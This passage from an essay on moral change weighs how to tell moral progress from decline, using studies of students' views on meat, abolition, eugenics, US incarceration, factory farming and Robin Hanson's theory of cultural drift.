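So a reading and a discussion can change behaviour without protest from the animals, at least for a while. It is less clear that the arguments caused the change. In the first study, students' opinions about meat were only weakly related to what they bought. In the second, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across classes, and one assistant reported that others seemed to follow a student who stood up and announced that they would pledge. Tomas's circle may have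 influenced him in the same way.

But the method doesn't work for every conclusion. Students who read that they should give up luxuries to help the poor were no more likely to condemn luxury than students who read about meat, and were slightly less willing to give it up. This is some evidence that the content of the meat argument mattered. As with the egoist novel, an equally skilful article on the other side would be a better check.

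### What separates the cases

Learning and intelligence don't distinguish good changes in moral belief from bad ones, since Bentham, Dew and the eugenicists all had plenty of both. Neither does sincerity or willingness to suffer for a principle, since Himmler was proud of his burden. Religious belief, pity and even concern for a wider group of people also appear on both sides. Eugenicists, for example, cared about future generations.

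A more promising difference is whether the people a belief harmed could speak and be believed. Enslaved people helped change British opinion through books and revolts, but Southern law kept them quiet, and Carrie Buck's lawyer barely defended her. It also seems to matter whether people profited from their own conclusions. Quakers lost money when they freed their slaves, whereas Fitzhugh told planters that they could keep theirs in good conscience.

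Neither difference sorts every case. Bentham reached a good conclusion even though the men he defended couldn't speak openly. Chesterton could attack eugenics in public, but the sterilisations went on. Supporters of a good cause can also profit from it, as British manufacturers might have done from free trade. We also have to decide whose losses count. Slaveholders lost heavily when their slaves were freed, and Parliament listened to them very carefully.

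We can apply the first test to Mira and Tomas without settling who is right. Tomas's new view is worse for the people he used to help, none of whom were present when he adopted it. Mira's is worse for her parents, who could at least object to her directly. This makes Tomas's conclusion less reliable, though it could still be true.

### Decline and drift

The same questions help with changes that many people consider a decline. In 1972, US prisons and jails held about 160 people per 100,000 residents, and by 2007 they held more than 750. Over the same period, many Americans lost faith in rehabilitation and came to think that criminals deserved long sentences. Politicians listened to victims of crime, including many in poor neighbourhoods who had good reason to be afraid. Prisoners had less influence, and in most states they couldn't vote. People who think the sentences were deserved, or that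 they prevented much worse crime, won't call this a decline.

Factory farming spread with little argument. Farmers moved animals indoors because it was cheaper, and few shoppers saw the sheds, so people's behaviour may have become worse without any change in their values. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, draw lessons from abolition for ending animal farming, though chickens can't speak for themselves as the formerly enslaved writer Equiano did.

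The economist Robin Hanson has a more general worry, which he calls cultural drift. In his view, people copy values from those around them, and for most of history competition kept the values that helped a group survive. There were thousands of small cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed many of those with bad habits. Today, most people belong to a few enormous cultures that are too rich and peaceful to fail quickly. Their values also change faster, often because activists have campaigned for new ones. He therefore expects these values to drift away from what helps a culture survive. His main evidence is that birth rates in rich countries have fallen below the level needed to replace the population. He thinks that small groups with many children, such as the Amish, may eventually take over.

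Hanson's argument gives us a reason to distrust the feeling that moral changes must be progress because they are recent and popular. But its standard for values is whether they help a culture survive and spread, and slaveholding cultures survived for thousands of years. A change could be drift in his sense and still be an improvement, as abolition would have been even if it had lowered the birth rate. He can reply that good values won't last if the people who hold them die out. That is a reason to look for ways to keep both the values and the people, but it doesn't show which values are good.

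### Few cases, chosen by present values

Even a feature that matched every case would be weak evidence. Suppose we had seven clear examples of progress or decline. A feature unrelated to progress that was present in each with a probability of one half would match our verdicts on all seven with a probability of 1/128. Someone who tried a hundred such features would have a slightly better than even chance of finding one that matched perfectly. Historians can't easily collect more cases, and the ones they have aren't independent. For example, British abolitionists learned from Quakers in Philadelphia, and Americans argued about what had happened in Jamaica.

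We also choose the cases by our present values, as Kitcher does. If the South had won the Civil War and kept slavery, its historians might list abolition in Jamaica among the great moral mistakes. They might say that the British had ignored the planters, who knew the plantations best, and that falling sugar exports proved the planters right. But they would still have to explain why so many slaves ran away, and they could do that only by saying that the slaves misjudged their own interests or that those interests didn't matter.
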